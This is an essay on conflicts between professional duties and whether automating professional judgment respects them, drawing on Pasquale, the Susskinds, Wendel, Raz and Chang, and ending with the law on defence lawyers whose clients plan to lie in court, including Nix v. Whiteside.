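# Value conflicts in professional practice and the case for human discretion

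## Professional discretion and the case for keeping it human

Lawyers, doctors and teachers have several duties that sometimes conflict. Much of the debate over whether machines should take on professional work is about how those conflicts should be handled. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale gave three examples in *Automating the Professions*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books. A lawyer owes a client zealous advocacy, pressing the client's case as hard as the law allows, but is also an officer of the court and owes it honesty. A doctor may be able to lengthen a patient's life only by making the remaining time worse. A teacher can choose between attending to a disruptive student and ordering the student out so that the others can learn.

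Each of these is a value conflict, in which every available course sacrifices something the professional has a duty to protect. Pasquale raised them against *The Future of the Professions* (2015), in which Richard Susskind, a writer on law and technology, and his son Daniel Susskind, an economist, predicted that machines would come to do most of what professionals do. Pasquale replied that the conflicts are intractable and that we mark their importance by "insisting that a human be directly responsible for them". He argued that handling them by routine or by robot fails to respect the dignity of the client, patient or student being served.

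### What sets a profession apart

Many experts are not professionals in this sense. A skilled programmer needs no licence, and an employer can tell the programmer what to build. The sociologist Eliot Freidson, on whom Pasquale draws, defined a profession in *Theory and the Professions* (1989) as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. The old crafts had that control too, but Freidson held that professional work differs from craft work because it rests on abstract knowledge that recruits learn in a university. It differs from unskilled work because it requires discretionary judgment. Members also hold a near-exclusive right to perform certain tasks, usually through a licence that follows an approved course of training, and law or custom lets only members supervise and evaluate the work.

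That is close to a monopoly, and Freidson asked why any state would grant one. He answered that professions persuade the state to do so. A profession argues that its work is unusually important, that lay people cannot judge it, and that its members care more about their clients' good than their own income. Codes of ethics and disciplinary bodies exist partly to make the last claim believable. The duty to put the person served first is therefore, among other things, a condition of the licence.

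Professional discretion is the authority to choose, but only among the options the rules permit, and the responsibility to answer for that choice. A school's behaviour policy may allow a teacher to warn a student, move the student to another desk or send the student out. The teacher must be ready to explain the choice and, if it was a bad one, take the blame and put things right.

Pasquale relies on Freidson for more than the 1989 article supports. Freidson later presented professionalism, in *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2001), as an alternative to both the market and bureaucracy, in which workers with specialized knowledge organize their own work, free of managers' directives and market pressure. Pasquale adopts this picture and argues further that professionals have autonomy mainly because they must handle intractable conflicts of values and because society has charged them with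 protecting values other than economic ones. In 1989, Freidson explained the same autonomy by successful lobbying, and thought that professions' claims about themselves rarely, if ever, match their performance. He also observed that salaried practice is far more common than solo practice in most professions, which is hard to reconcile with Pasquale's remark that professionals work primarily for clients or patients and not for bosses. A licence permits discretion but does not guarantee much of it, and the amount varies even among lawyers. Citing a study of the Chicago bar, Freidson noted that lawyers in large firms with corporate clients have less power over those clients than neighbourhood lawyers have over theirs.

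### The Susskinds' thesis

Susskind and Susskind (2018) accept most of this description but doubt that the arrangement is still worth keeping. *The Future of the Professions*, a paper that summarizes their book, starts from the fact that nobody can know everything, so people need practical expertise that they lack. In an age of print, the workable solution was to train specialists and give them exclusive rights in return for looking after a body of knowledge. The Susskinds call this the grand bargain. They think it now serves people badly, mainly because most people cannot afford a first-rate professional, or any professional.

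The Susskinds begin their argument for automation by dividing jobs into tasks. Many of a lawyer's or doctor's tasks, they argue, are routine, and less expert people can do some of these while machines can do others. In a 2017 lecture, *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, they gave the example of eBay, where about 60 million disputes arose among users each year and 52 million ended without a human mediator. They expected professionals to move to new tasks in the medium term rather than lose their work altogether, but expected substitution to dominate in the long run.

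Professionals tend to argue that their work takes judgment, which no machine has. The Susskinds think this argument rests on what they call the AI fallacy, the mistaken assumption that a system can match an expert only by copying the expert's thinking. Garry Kasparov could not have explained how he played chess, and in the 1980s researchers concluded that no program could reach his level. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat him by searching up to 330 million moves a second. The Susskinds argue that the problem judgment solves is uncertainty, since people consult professionals when they do not understand their situation or know what to do. Systems that learn from very many past cases often handle uncertainty better than a human can. The Susskinds cite a Stanford program that compared photographs of skin lesions with 129,450 earlier cases and identified cancers as accurately as leading dermatologists.

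In *AI, Work and 'Outcome-Thinking'* (2018), Richard Susskind argued that professionals should not take comfort from the tasks that machines cannot do, because a new method may reach the same outcome without those tasks. He had told a meeting of two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. Similarly, litigants want a fair and final resolution and have no particular wish for courts. No robot can deliver a closing speech, but an online court in which a human judge decides on written submissions does not need closing speeches.

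This argument is strong when the alternative to a machine is no help at all, because someone who cannot pay a lawyer gains nothing from the discretion lawyers exercise for other people. Pasquale answers that governments could tax the wealthy to pay for poor people's access to human experts. That is a fair reply about what ought to happen, but it does little for someone who needs advice before governments act.

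### Automation, and the kind of problem it solves

Automation here means settling a case without a human exercising judgment on it, whether through software or a fixed rule. A school that excludes every student who brings in a knife, whatever the circumstances, has automated that decision without a computer. A program that advises a doctor does not automate the decision if the doctor still weighs the case, but it does if the doctor approves every recommendation without reading it.

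The Susskinds describe a form of automation in which rules are built into the equipment. A Solitaire player can cheat with real cards by putting a red five on a red six, but on a phone the card springs back. Pasquale imagines a harsher example, in which red-light cameras trigger a fine and debit it automatically, with no right to dispute the ticket. He thinks this system would make a mockery of due process.

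In neither case has human choice vanished, because somebody wrote the rule. Automation moves the choice from the person who meets the patient to a rule-writer who never will. Pasquale, in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, an essay on medicine and education, points out that American physicians had at least five sets of guidelines for treating congestive heart failure, and that doctors who usually worked for the defence in malpractice cases wrote looser guidelines than those who usually worked for plaintiffs.

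Whether that is a loss depends on the kind of problem. A dermatologist who cannot tell whether a mole is cancerous is uncertain about a fact, and more data or a better instrument will reduce that uncertainty. An oncologist may know that a treatment will add three months and that the patient will spend most of them in hospital, but the doctor and patient still have to decide what those months are worth. A conflict of interest is a third kind of problem. A surgeon who earns a fee only if the patient agrees to an operation has a private stake in the advice, but no duty to protect that income. Removing the fee or sending the patient to someone else resolves the conflict without losing anything of value.

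In real cases, prognoses are rarely so exact, and a doctor may be unsure of the facts, torn about the values and paid per procedure all at once. But the distinction limits the Susskinds' argument about judgment. Insofar as judgment is a response to uncertainty, a machine that handles uncertainty better makes it redundant, but better prediction does not replace any part of judgment that consists in deciding what to give up. Pasquale makes this point by describing algorithms as tools for optimization, which must be given a goal. An orthopaedic patient might learn to live with a slight ache, try a drug or begin physical therapy, and doctors, insurers and administrators can reasonably differ over which result would count as success.

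A defender of the Susskinds could reasonably reply that a system could find out how the patient ranks what they care about and apply that ranking, which would turn the conflict back into a question of fact about one person's preferences. This answer works best in the doctor's case, where both goods belong to the patient. It works less well for the lawyer and the teacher, who owe one of the conflicting duties to somebody else. The preferences of the client or the disruptive student cannot settle what the lawyer owes the court or what the teacher owes the class.

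### Three claims that can come apart

Some of Pasquale's review is a forecast. He doubted that software could soon cope with unusual facts and open-ended laws, or imitate the flexibility of a good nurse. Those doubts concerned the software of the mid-2010s, and they have dated as systems have become far more capable. He has since been careful about prediction himself, conceding to the podcast host Luke Robert Mason in *New Laws of Robotics w/ Frank Pasquale* that he could not say whether robots would run most classrooms in 50 to 70 years. The argument from value conflict does not need the forecast. It consists of three claims that would matter even if machines could do everything:

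- **Intractability.** Some conflicts between professional duties have no general solution, so someone must use discretion each time.
- **Responsibility.** Societies insist that a human answer directly for how such conflicts come out.
- **Respect.** Settling them by routine or by machine fails to respect the dignity of the person served.

Pasquale combines these three points in a few sentences, which makes them easy to accept or reject together, but any one could hold without the others. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients with equal claims to it, and draws lots. The conflict remains intractable, but nobody is accountable for which patient won, and both may feel that the hospital treated them with respect. Now suppose a pharmacist must sign for every dose that a program calculates. The dose has a correct answer, and calculating it automatically does not demean the patient,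 but the hospital still wants a human to be accountable for it. Finally, suppose a school excludes a student under an automatic rule, in a case so clear that any sensible head teacher would have done the same. No values conflict, and nobody outside the school demands a human decision, but the student might still complain, with some justification, that no one listened first.

The separation exposes a gap in Pasquale's argument, because intractability alone does not establish who should choose. If neither course is better, a human's choice is no more correct than a machine's or a coin toss. Pasquale needs to appeal to responsibility or respect to get from "there is no right answer" to "a human must decide".

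It also means that different evidence bears on each claim. Intractability is first a question for philosophers, who disagree about whether two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Professional rules offer a practical test. A rule that told lawyers exactly what to do about a lying client would count against intractability if it left no real duty unmet, but not if it merely put one duty above another.

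The argument from responsibility makes a claim about what societies do, so evidence from legislation, professional codes and disciplinary practice can confirm or refute it. The hard part is distinguishing a human who makes the decision from one who only signs the form. In his later work, Pasquale calls for a human who makes the decision. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, he argues that a legitimate legal order needs reasons expressed in language by a responsible person. In an interview with Sandeep Vaheesan, *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, he describes the teacher as someone within reach who can review a test that a machine has graded badly, but concedes that a teacher's wish to keep earning a salary is no argument against educational AI.

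The appeal to respect is a moral claim, and experiments can test only part of it. They can show whether people feel slighted when a machine decides, but people can fail to notice a wrong or take offence when no wrong was done. Richard Susskind, discussing the limits of outcome-thinking, allowed that some processes might be valuable in themselves but said he struggled to find examples. A hearing from someone who can understand what is at stake is the obvious candidate.

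The Susskinds do not think that machines should do everything they can do. They ask whether we would be comfortable with systems that passed life sentences or turned off life support, and they call for public debate on where the moral limits lie. Pasquale replies that they would like such dilemmas to be rare because their thesis depends on it, but that medicine is full of them. Researchers can use surveys and records to study how often professionals face a true conflict of duties and what they do then. In Freidson's judgment, scholars knew least about this side of the professions, the work itself, though they knew a fair amount about associations, schools and credentials.

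## Can a profession's values be ranked against each other?

Pasquale's claim that some professional conflicts are intractable depends on an older dispute in philosophy. Monists hold that all values reduce to one, or that a single value can rank the others. Pluralists deny this for at least some values. If monism is right, there is a correct answer to how far loyalty to a client should give way to honesty towards a court. Lawyers may fail to find it, but a better method or machine might succeed. If pluralism is right, some conflicts have no correct answer.

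The legal scholar W. Bradley Wendel, in *Value Pluralism in Legal Ethics* (2000), argued for pluralism about the work of American lawyers. He thought most writers on legal ethics were monists, who picked one value, such as loyalty or social justice, and tried to show that it came first. The preamble to the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct avoids the issue in a different way, by describing a lawyer's responsibilities to clients, the legal system and the public as "usually harmonious".

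Wendel built his case on everyday problems rather than tragic ones. In one, a lawyer named Alice defends a large employer against a claim of age discrimination. Bill, the inexperienced lawyer on the other side, must ask for a trial date within 30 days or the court will strike out the case. Three days before the deadline, Bill's mother is ill, and he asks Alice to agree to an extension. Alice knows that such an agreement has no effect without the court's approval, but Bill apparently does not. Her client wants her to win by any means that will not get the company into trouble. If she agrees and says nothing, someone with a potentially good claim will lose it. The professional rules probably allow Alice to refuse the worthless agreement, but no rule specifically forbids her from taking advantage of Bill's mistake.

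Wendel drew on the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin for the wider theory. Berlin held that human ends are many and sometimes conflict, so people cannot avoid choosing between them. He also thought monism dangerous, because rulers who believe in one formula for the good life will sacrifice individual liberty to it. But a dangerous belief could still be true, so pluralists need a more direct argument against monism.

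### The small-improvement argument

Two values can lack a common unit and still be ranked. Wendel mentions studies in which people broadly agreed on which injury cases were the most outrageous, but not at all on how many dollars of punitive damages each deserved. To show that values can't be ranked, the pluralist therefore has to find options that are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

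The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a homely example, which Wendel reports. Raz could stay at home with a book and a glass of scotch or go for a walk in the park, and he is indifferent between them. The argument from this case has five steps:

1. Neither the evening with scotch nor the walk is better than the other.
2. An evening with port would be better than the evening with scotch.
3. The evening with port is still no better than the walk.
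4. If the evening with scotch and the walk were equally good, anything better than the first would be better than the second.
5. So they are not equally good.

The fourth step follows from what equality means. If two bags balance exactly, adding a coin to one tips the scales. A small improvement to one of Raz's options does not settle the choice in this way, and the same is true of many larger choices. An extra £500 a year in the law would rarely settle the matter for a student torn between becoming a clarinettist and becoming a solicitor. Anyone who rejects the argument has to deny the first step or the third, by saying that one option is better and that Raz cannot tell.

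The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the conclusion but thinks Raz draws the wrong lesson from it. She argues that options like these can be compared through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter on artificial intelligence, she calls such options "on a par". Typically, each is better in some respects, and they differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she blamed ethics, law and economics for assuming that values must behave like lengths and weights, which can only be greater, smaller or equal.

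Chang calls options "incomparable" only when reason cannot compare them at all, while Raz uses the word more broadly, so that it also covers options on a par. Raz thought that when reason fails to decide between options, people normally pick one because they want to. Chang agrees that nothing about two truly incomparable options would rule out tossing a coin, but she thinks a coin toss is the wrong way to choose between options on a par. Her workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025), gives the examples of placing a child in foster care, sentencing a prisoner and marking a final examination. A hospital that draws lots between two patients for its only ventilator is not a counterexample, because the patients have equal claims.

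### The weight that neither value supplies

To illustrate what a ranking would require, suppose Alice scores each of her two options from 0 to 10 for loyalty to her client and for fairness to the other side, weights each score by how much she decides that value counts, and adds the results.

| Course | Loyalty | Fairness | Total if loyalty counts for 50% | Total at 60% | Total at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
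| Agree and say nothing | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Warn Bill | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

If *w* is loyalty's share of the weight, silence scores 9*w* + 1(1 − *w*), or 1 + 8*w*, and warning Bill scores 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 2*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.6, so Alice should warn Bill if *w* is lower and keep quiet if it is higher.

Alice can improve her scores by finding out more, for instance about how strong the discrimination claim is. But she can't learn whether the weight should be above or below 0.6 from any further fact about what loyalty or fairness requires, so she decides the conflict when she sets the weight. The 0.6 figure is meaningful only relative to her two scales, since stretching one of them would move the point at which the ranking flips.

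A single weight also fails to describe someone in Raz's position. Suppose Alice settles on 0.6, which gives a tie, and then finds a slightly fairer way to warn Bill that scores 7.5 instead of 7. This raises the total for warning him to 6.0 and breaks the tie. If Alice is still torn, no single weight matches her judgment, but a range might. Suppose she regards every weight from 0.5 to 0.7 as reasonable, and calls one option better only if it scores higher at all of them. Both before and after the improvement, silence scores higher at the top of the range and warning Bill scores higher at the bottom, so she calls neither better. A person or a program can do these sums easily, but someone still has to choose the range, just as Alice had to choose the single weight.

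### What monists can say in reply

Monists can try to weigh conflicting values by appealing to a higher one. Chang calls this a covering value, the respect in which things are compared. Chalk and cheese, for example, seem impossible to compare until somebody asks which makes the better housewarming present. For lawyers, the obvious candidate is justice. But one lawyer will say that justice in the long run requires lawyers who fight hard for their clients, and another that clients are entitled only to as much loyalty as justice allows. They give loyalty to clients different weights because each lawyer's idea of justice already includes a ranking.

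Wendel's longest illustration comes from the writer John McPhee, who went hiking with the conservationist David Brower and the mining geologist Charles Park near a proposed copper mine in the Glacier Peak Wilderness in Washington State. Park thought a country's standard of living depends on its minerals, so mining should come first. Brower thought no one could put a price on the mountain. They could have agreed to seek the best use of the land, but to identify it they would first have had to settle how much beauty and copper matter.

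Welfare is a less flexible covering value than justice, and a utilitarian does have an answer for Alice, which is that she should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Wendel objects that this makes loyalty worth only the happiness it produces, whereas a loyal person may stay loyal even when doing so lowers total happiness. The objection shows that utilitarianism would change how lawyers think about their duties, but not that it is false. Wendel also cites the jury that awarded huge punitive damages against Ford after the company used a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to redesign the Pinto, a small car. He concedes in a note that a car with nearly perfect protection would be a tank, so anyone who designs an affordable car must trade some safety for a lower cost. People evidently can make such trades, but it does not follow that they discovered the right rate of exchange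 instead of choosing one.

Priority rules avoid weights by putting one duty first. In 1993 a federal appeals court declared that a lawyer's duties to a client ultimately yield to the duty to guard against deceit in the courts. Wendel thought the case easy because the lawyer had invoked a bogus duty of loyalty to avoid punishment for an obvious fraud. Philosophers have proposed priority rules too, but John Rawls and Robert Nozick disagreed about which principles should come first, and Wendel concludes that any such ordering depends on a prior theory of the good society. A strict ordering also has harsh results. If fairness always came first, Alice would have to warn Bill even if this ruined her client and made the proceedings only a hundredth of a point fairer. A profession can adopt a priority rule, for example about a client who intends to lie in court, but in doing so it decides how much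 weight each duty gets.

The lower-ranked duty may also still apply. The philosopher Bernard Williams, on whom Wendel draws, described a moral conflict as a situation in which someone ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Either choice may leave moral residue, the regret or debt that remains because a real duty went unmet. Wendel gives the example of Frank Armani, a New York defence lawyer. A client charged with murder told him that he had killed several other young women, and where he had hidden their bodies. Armani kept the secret while the women's parents pleaded for news. He concluded that his duty to the client came first, but he said of the parents, "I caused them pain."

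Wendel argues that monism cannot account for this residue, because someone who has done the most good available should have nothing to regret. But a monist can accept that some justified choices leave real claims unmet. When the hospital draws lots for its ventilator, only one kind of value is at stake, and the staff may still regret failing the patient who lost. So although residue is good evidence that a duty still held after the decision, it is poor evidence that the duty could not be ranked against others.

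### Incomparable, or only hard to judge?

Some philosophers suspect that seemingly incomparable options are just hard for people to judge. If the young musician could live a whole life as a clarinettist, return to the start and live another as a solicitor, one of the two might turn out to be better. Wendel answers that no human can compare lives this way, so for human purposes the options remain incomparable.

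That answer may satisfy a lawyer with a decision to make, but it doesn't help Pasquale. If options are hard to rank only because human knowledge is limited, a machine that knows more might be able to rank them, and the Susskinds' argument about judgment and uncertainty would apply after all. Pasquale needs Wendel's other answer, that some conflicts would remain even with full information. Suppose everyone knew that the United States had enough copper and enough scenery. Americans would still have to decide whether to be a little richer or to keep a little more wilderness.

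Chang makes the same point with two cups of tea. Someone tasting a jasmine tea and a rooibos knows everything relevant to which tastes better to them at that moment. They may still judge that neither tastes better, and that slightly improving one would not make it the better tea. Chang admits the example is trivial, but it rules out ignorance as an explanation. It does not rule out vagueness, since "tastier", like "bald", might have no sharp boundary. Chang replies that people can settle a vague case by stipulation, such as by deciding that an odd-looking vehicle counts as a bus, but that no court could decide a child's future that way. A defender of vagueness could answer that the court owes the child more care because so much is at stake, and that explaining this does not require a fourth relation between the options.

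That dispute is still open, but Pasquale does not need to settle it. If the options are on a par, cannot be compared, or are separated only by a vague boundary, no undiscovered fact makes one of them better, and more data will not help. There could be a general solution only if every hard choice were hard because of ignorance, and the Glacier Peak case makes that hard to believe.

### How lawyers choose with reasons

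Wendel thinks that lawyers usually have reasons for decisions like Alice's, so pluralism doesn't reduce them to matters of taste. Many of these reasons come from professional tradition. Values that nobody can rank in the abstract may have a settled order within a community that has faced the same conflict many times. Another of Wendel's problems concerns Carlos, a lawyer who believes that his client's pesticide is dangerous and sees that overworked government lawyers have missed the evidence. Every practising litigator Wendel spoke to about a version of this case said that Carlos had no duty to help the government lawyers. Lawyers learn such answers more from colleagues' stories than from rulebooks. Wendel argues that these traditions can still change. For example, lawyers for the civil rights organization NAACP attacked segregation partly with older precedents, including *Plessy v. Ferguson*,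 which had upheld segregation but stressed formal equality.

Tradition is less help to Alice. In a small town, where the same lawyers meet often, her colleagues would condemn her for exploiting Bill's mistake. Wendel thinks few personal-injury lawyers in a big city would object. He traces such differences to rival ideals of the lawyer. John W. Davis spent his career defending property and established institutions, while Clarence Darrow spent his fighting concentrated power. Wendel thinks the profession needs both kinds of lawyer and that neither ideal is the true one. He is also wary of letting the more respectable lawyers define good behaviour. In six fields of American practice, lawyers who challenged the establishment had less prestige than their opponents, which suggests that a reputation for sharp practice may partly reflect who a lawyer's clients are.

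Katherine Kruse (2011), in *Professional Role and Professional Judgment*, describes a case from her own teaching in which the right decision depended on how the lawyer saw her role. A law student represented a 15-year-old charged with burglary for cutting the tags off a hat in a shop. The charge would be dismissed if he stayed out of trouble for six months and attended a drug awareness class, but his family had been unable to pay the $30 fee. Lawyers may not give clients financial help with litigation, except that they may pay an indigent client's court costs and litigation expenses, and the fee did not clearly fit either category. The rule is meant to stop lawyers from encouraging needless lawsuits while giving poor people access to the courts, and these purposes narrowed the question but did not settle it. A lawyer who saw herself mainly as the boy's defender would be inclined to pay and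 get the charge dismissed. One who shared the juvenile court's aim of rehabilitation might worry that paying would hide his reluctance to attend. Kruse adds that academic theories of the lawyer's role do not remove the choice, because a lawyer must also choose among the theories.

When traditions diverge, Wendel looks to the decision-maker's own past. He imagines an official who has spent her career protecting wilderness and becomes convinced that a particular mine is permissible. She might still be right to refuse approval or resign, because she long ago chose to give conservation more weight than an impartial calculation would. The values alone don't settle how much weight each should get, so her history does. Wendel calls this narrative unity and accepts that it makes ethical decisions less predictable, since two conscientious lawyers may treat the same case differently.

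Wendel considers three objections. The most serious is that evil people can be consistent. In a story by Denis Diderot, a man wins the trust of a Jewish friend, steals his fortune and then betrays him to the Inquisition, and the narrator admires the perfect unity of his character. Wendel answers that past commitments count only among courses that a genuine professional tradition already permits, and only if others could accept the reasons behind them. The second objection is that a professional's private character should stay out of the job. Wendel replies that a lawyer who excludes it loses the sympathy and moral understanding needed to give advice. The third is that pluralism may look like relativism. Wendel follows Raz, who held that a nun and a mother can have different virtues that no single life could combine, but did not hold that every way of life has some virtue.

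These replies work against villains and cynics, but they do not fully justify the decision to the people it affects. Alice's past may explain why she gives loyalty a weight of 0.7, but it gives Bill's client no reason to accept that weight. A different lawyer might have let the case survive.

### Who has to choose the weight

Software can apply any weight it is given. It can compare Alice's courses at 0.5, 0.7 and every value in between, and report that the answer depends on the weight. Health economists already do something similar when they fix the quality weights behind a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and use a formula to compare treatments. Incomparability therefore leaves the same gap in Pasquale's argument, because it shows that someone or something must choose the weight, but not that the choice must fall to a human, let alone to the professional handling the case.

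Wendel's own account does not fill this gap. Software could learn how a professional community usually ranks its duties from rulings, disciplinary decisions and the stories lawyers tell. Past commitments look more distinctively human, and Wendel contrasts people who rank goods in their own way with "utility-machines". But a program can follow a settled ranking more consistently than a person can. It may still lack a ranking that is its own, as the conservationist's is. Incomparability does not settle whether the person served has a claim to a decider with such a ranking. That question is about recognition respect, the respect owed to anyone simply as a person.

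### Chang on machines and hard choices

Chang argued at an Oxford colloquium in February 2025 that AI designers make two fundamental mistakes about human values, according to Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. The first, her workshop draft explains, is to use measurable stand-ins for values. Amazon, for example, built a recruiting tool that looked for people like its past hires and so marked down applicants who mentioned a women's chess club. The second is to assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another, so that their systems can only recommend one of them or toss a coin. Engineers often set the weights given to values themselves, adjusting them until the results look right in a small sample of cases. Chang objects that these weights may fail in new cases, because how much a value matters depends on the context.

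In Chang's alternative design, the machine would recognize hard choices and hand them to people. Suppose a hiring program finds its two leading candidates on a par. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The hiring committee might commit itself to productivity. The program would then raise the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, and use the new weight for later applicants. Chang thinks that such a commitment creates a new reason, much as committing to one of several equally eligible partners can make him the right person to spend a life with. Even a perfect prediction of what the committee would have chosen is no substitute, because without an actual commitment the program would go on to rank candidates whom the committee's real values leave on a par.

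Responding to a column by Chang on the subject, Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, objected that deep learning systems already weigh many possibilities, as humans do. But Chang's complaint is about how two options can relate to each other, not how many options a system considers. A stronger reply is that a program can already compare options over a range of weights and flag the cases where the ranking changes. Chang grants that some sophisticated systems allow for uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness, but insists that parity is different. Even if that philosophical question stays unsettled, a program that flags such cases could return the choice to a person. Downes also asked what the human values in question are, and thought there was no clear answer.

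If Chang is right about commitment, she gives a reason, which Wendel does not, why an actual human choice matters even when a machine could predict it. But her argument supports less than Pasquale claims. *Human in the Loop!* rejects confining machines to an advisory role. Chang expects them to make more and more choices for people and wants to make them safer, and the research project that Oxford's Faculty of Law describes in *The Parity Model* is meant to change how AI systems handle difficult decisions. In her hiring example, a committee commits once, and the program then ranks later applicants by the new weight, with no human reviewing those it can easily separate. Chang also allows that a person facing a hard choice may rationally "drift", choosing an option for reasons without committing to it. A professional who drifts has made a human decision without adding the value that was supposed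 to make it irreplaceable.

Commitment also works best in choices about one's own life. Someone who commits to a career or a partner changes what they themselves have reason to do. When a patient's future is at stake, the patient's commitment seems to matter rather than the doctor's. Alice cannot reduce what she owes Bill's client or the court by committing more firmly to her own client.

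## Lawyers: the client who intends to lie in court

A lawyer is the client's advocate and must keep the client's secrets. The lawyer is also an officer of the court, with a duty of candour that forbids misleading the court and, under some rules, requires correcting false evidence. The two roles are usually compatible, because courts reach better decisions when each side has an advocate. They conflict when a client tells the lawyer in confidence that he is going to lie on the witness stand.

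New York has removed "zealous advocacy", Pasquale's phrase for the first role, from its standards of conduct for lawyers, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Zealous Advocacy*. But lawyers there must still present a client's case forcefully, so the conflict remains.

### Freedman's trilemma

Monroe Freedman, a law professor, set out the problem in a 1966 lecture. Stephen Gillers, in *Monroe Freedman's Solution to the Criminal Defense Lawyer's Trilemma Is Wrong* (2006), describes the three duties involved. Competence requires a lawyer to find out everything that might help the client. Confidentiality generally forbids the lawyer to use what he learns except for the client's benefit. Candour may require him to reveal it to prevent or correct a fraud on the court.

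A lawyer can keep any two of these duties by giving up the third. One who avoids awkward questions has no secret to betray and no known lie to correct, but may miss the fact that would have won the case. One who asks and learns that the client plans to lie can either tell the judge, which breaks confidentiality, or keep quiet and let the client deceive the court. Freedman concluded that a lawyer whose client is accused of a crime should give up candour.

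Some judges thought a lawyer should not even argue this. In *Getting Honest About Client Perjury*, Freedman (2008) recalled that Warren Burger, the future Chief Justice, and two other federal judges began disbarment proceedings against him over the lecture. They charged that his opinions appeared to conflict with the American Bar Association's Canons of Professional Ethics. The attempt failed after four months of hearings and deliberations. Twenty years later, Burger wrote the Supreme Court's main opinion on the subject.

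### *Nix v. Whiteside*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986) arose from a killing in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Late one night in February 1977, Whiteside and two companions went to Calvin Love's apartment looking for marijuana. Love was in bed. An argument started, and at one point Love told his girlfriend to get his "piece". Whiteside stabbed Love in the chest, and later testified that Love had been reaching under his pillow and moving towards him. The trial court appointed Gary Robinson to defend Whiteside.

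Whiteside first told Robinson that Love had been pulling a pistol from under the pillow. When Robinson questioned him, Whiteside said he had not seen a gun but was convinced that Love had one, and he kept to this account until shortly before the trial. The police found no pistol, and neither companion had seen one. Robinson explained that Whiteside could claim self-defence even if there had been no gun, as long as he had reasonably believed that Love had one nearby.

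About a week before the trial, Whiteside changed his story and told Robinson and a second defence lawyer, Donna Paulsen, that Love had been holding something "metallic". When they questioned him, he mentioned another man's case in which there had been a gun, and said, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead." Robinson replied that this would be perjury and that he and Paulsen, as officers of the court, could not help him commit it. Robinson said that if Whiteside went ahead, he would have to tell the court that he believed his client was lying. He added that he could probably challenge that part of the testimony himself, and that he would seek to withdraw from the case.

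Whiteside gave in and testified that he "knew" Love had a gun, but admitted under cross-examination that he had not seen one. Robinson supported Whiteside's claim that he was afraid with evidence that Love had carried a sawed-off shotgun on other occasions, that the police might have searched carelessly and that Love's family had cleared out the apartment soon afterwards. The jury convicted Whiteside of second-degree murder, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

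Whiteside then asked for a new trial, claiming that he really had seen a gun and that his lawyers had stopped him from saying so. The trial judge believed the lawyers. The Iowa Supreme Court held that Robinson had been required to act as he did. A federal appeals court disagreed. It held that Robinson's threat to reveal a client's confidence had denied Whiteside the effective assistance of a lawyer, which the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees.

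All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that decision, but for different reasons. A defendant who complains of ineffective assistance must show that the lawyer made a serious error and that the error made the trial unfair. Burger, writing for five justices, found neither. He held that a lawyer's loyalty extends only to lawful conduct and that nobody has a right to testify falsely. In his view, a client who plans to lie is in the same position as one who plans to bribe a juror. The other four justices decided only that losing the chance to lie had not made Whiteside's trial unfair. One of them, William Brennan, wrote that the Court has no authority to make ethics rules for lawyers in state courts, so Burger's account of the correct response to a client who plans to lie was "pure discourse without force of law".

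Harry Blackmun explained the four justices' caution in an opinion available in full on FindLaw. He thought the right response could depend on how certain the lawyer is, when the lawyer discovers the plan and how the lawyer could dissuade the client. He therefore opposed a blanket rule that defence lawyers must reveal, or threaten to reveal, a client's planned perjury. He also pointed out that honesty had served Whiteside's interests, because other witnesses would have contradicted the lie and a jury that saw through it might have convicted him of first-degree murder.

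This makes *Nix* an easier case than the one that troubled Freedman. Robinson knew his client's story, gave him a vigorous defence and never had to carry out his threat. The decision left open what a lawyer should do when persuasion fails or the client has already lied.

### Three responses

The D.C. Bar's *Defense Counsel's Duties When Client Insists On Testifying Falsely*, a 1993 ethics opinion, concerns a client whose lawyer could not talk him out of lying in court. The lawyer had noted what the client wore at his first court appearance. The client stayed in jail to await trial, and shortly before it he said he wanted to argue that the police had arrested the wrong man. He told the lawyer where to find the clothes he said he had been arrested in, which the jail had mailed to an address he supplied. They did not match the notes. The client admitted that he had swapped clothes with someone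 in the jail, but he still wanted to use the defense. The case ended before the bar's ethics committee gave any advice, but it is a useful test of the three main responses to client perjury, all of which begin with trying to change the client's mind.

Freedman argues that the lawyer should withdraw if that will not harm the client, and otherwise carry on as normal. The lawyer would question the client in the usual way and rely on his answers in the closing speech, as far as sound tactics allowed, but would not rehearse the lie with him beforehand. Freedman would also let a lawyer present false testimony by the defendant's spouse, partner or parent. The client keeps his secret and his lawyer's full help, but the lawyer presents a lie to the jury as the truth.

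The District of Columbia takes a middle course between silence and disclosure. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.3*, a lawyer who cannot dissuade an accused client from lying must ask the court's permission to withdraw. If withdrawing would seriously harm the client, the lawyer may let him tell his story in narrative form, without the usual questions and answers. The lawyer must not ask questions meant to bring out the lie, or rely on it in the closing speech.

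The D.C. Bar's 1993 opinion allowed the lawyer to ask one general question to start the false part of the story, and to question the client normally on anything he was expected to answer truthfully. The Bar suggested putting ordinary questions before and after the narrative to make the change of style less obvious. The lawyer could still argue that the prosecution had not proved its case. But if the client's only testimony was the lie about the clothes, the lawyer could not ask the jury to believe him.

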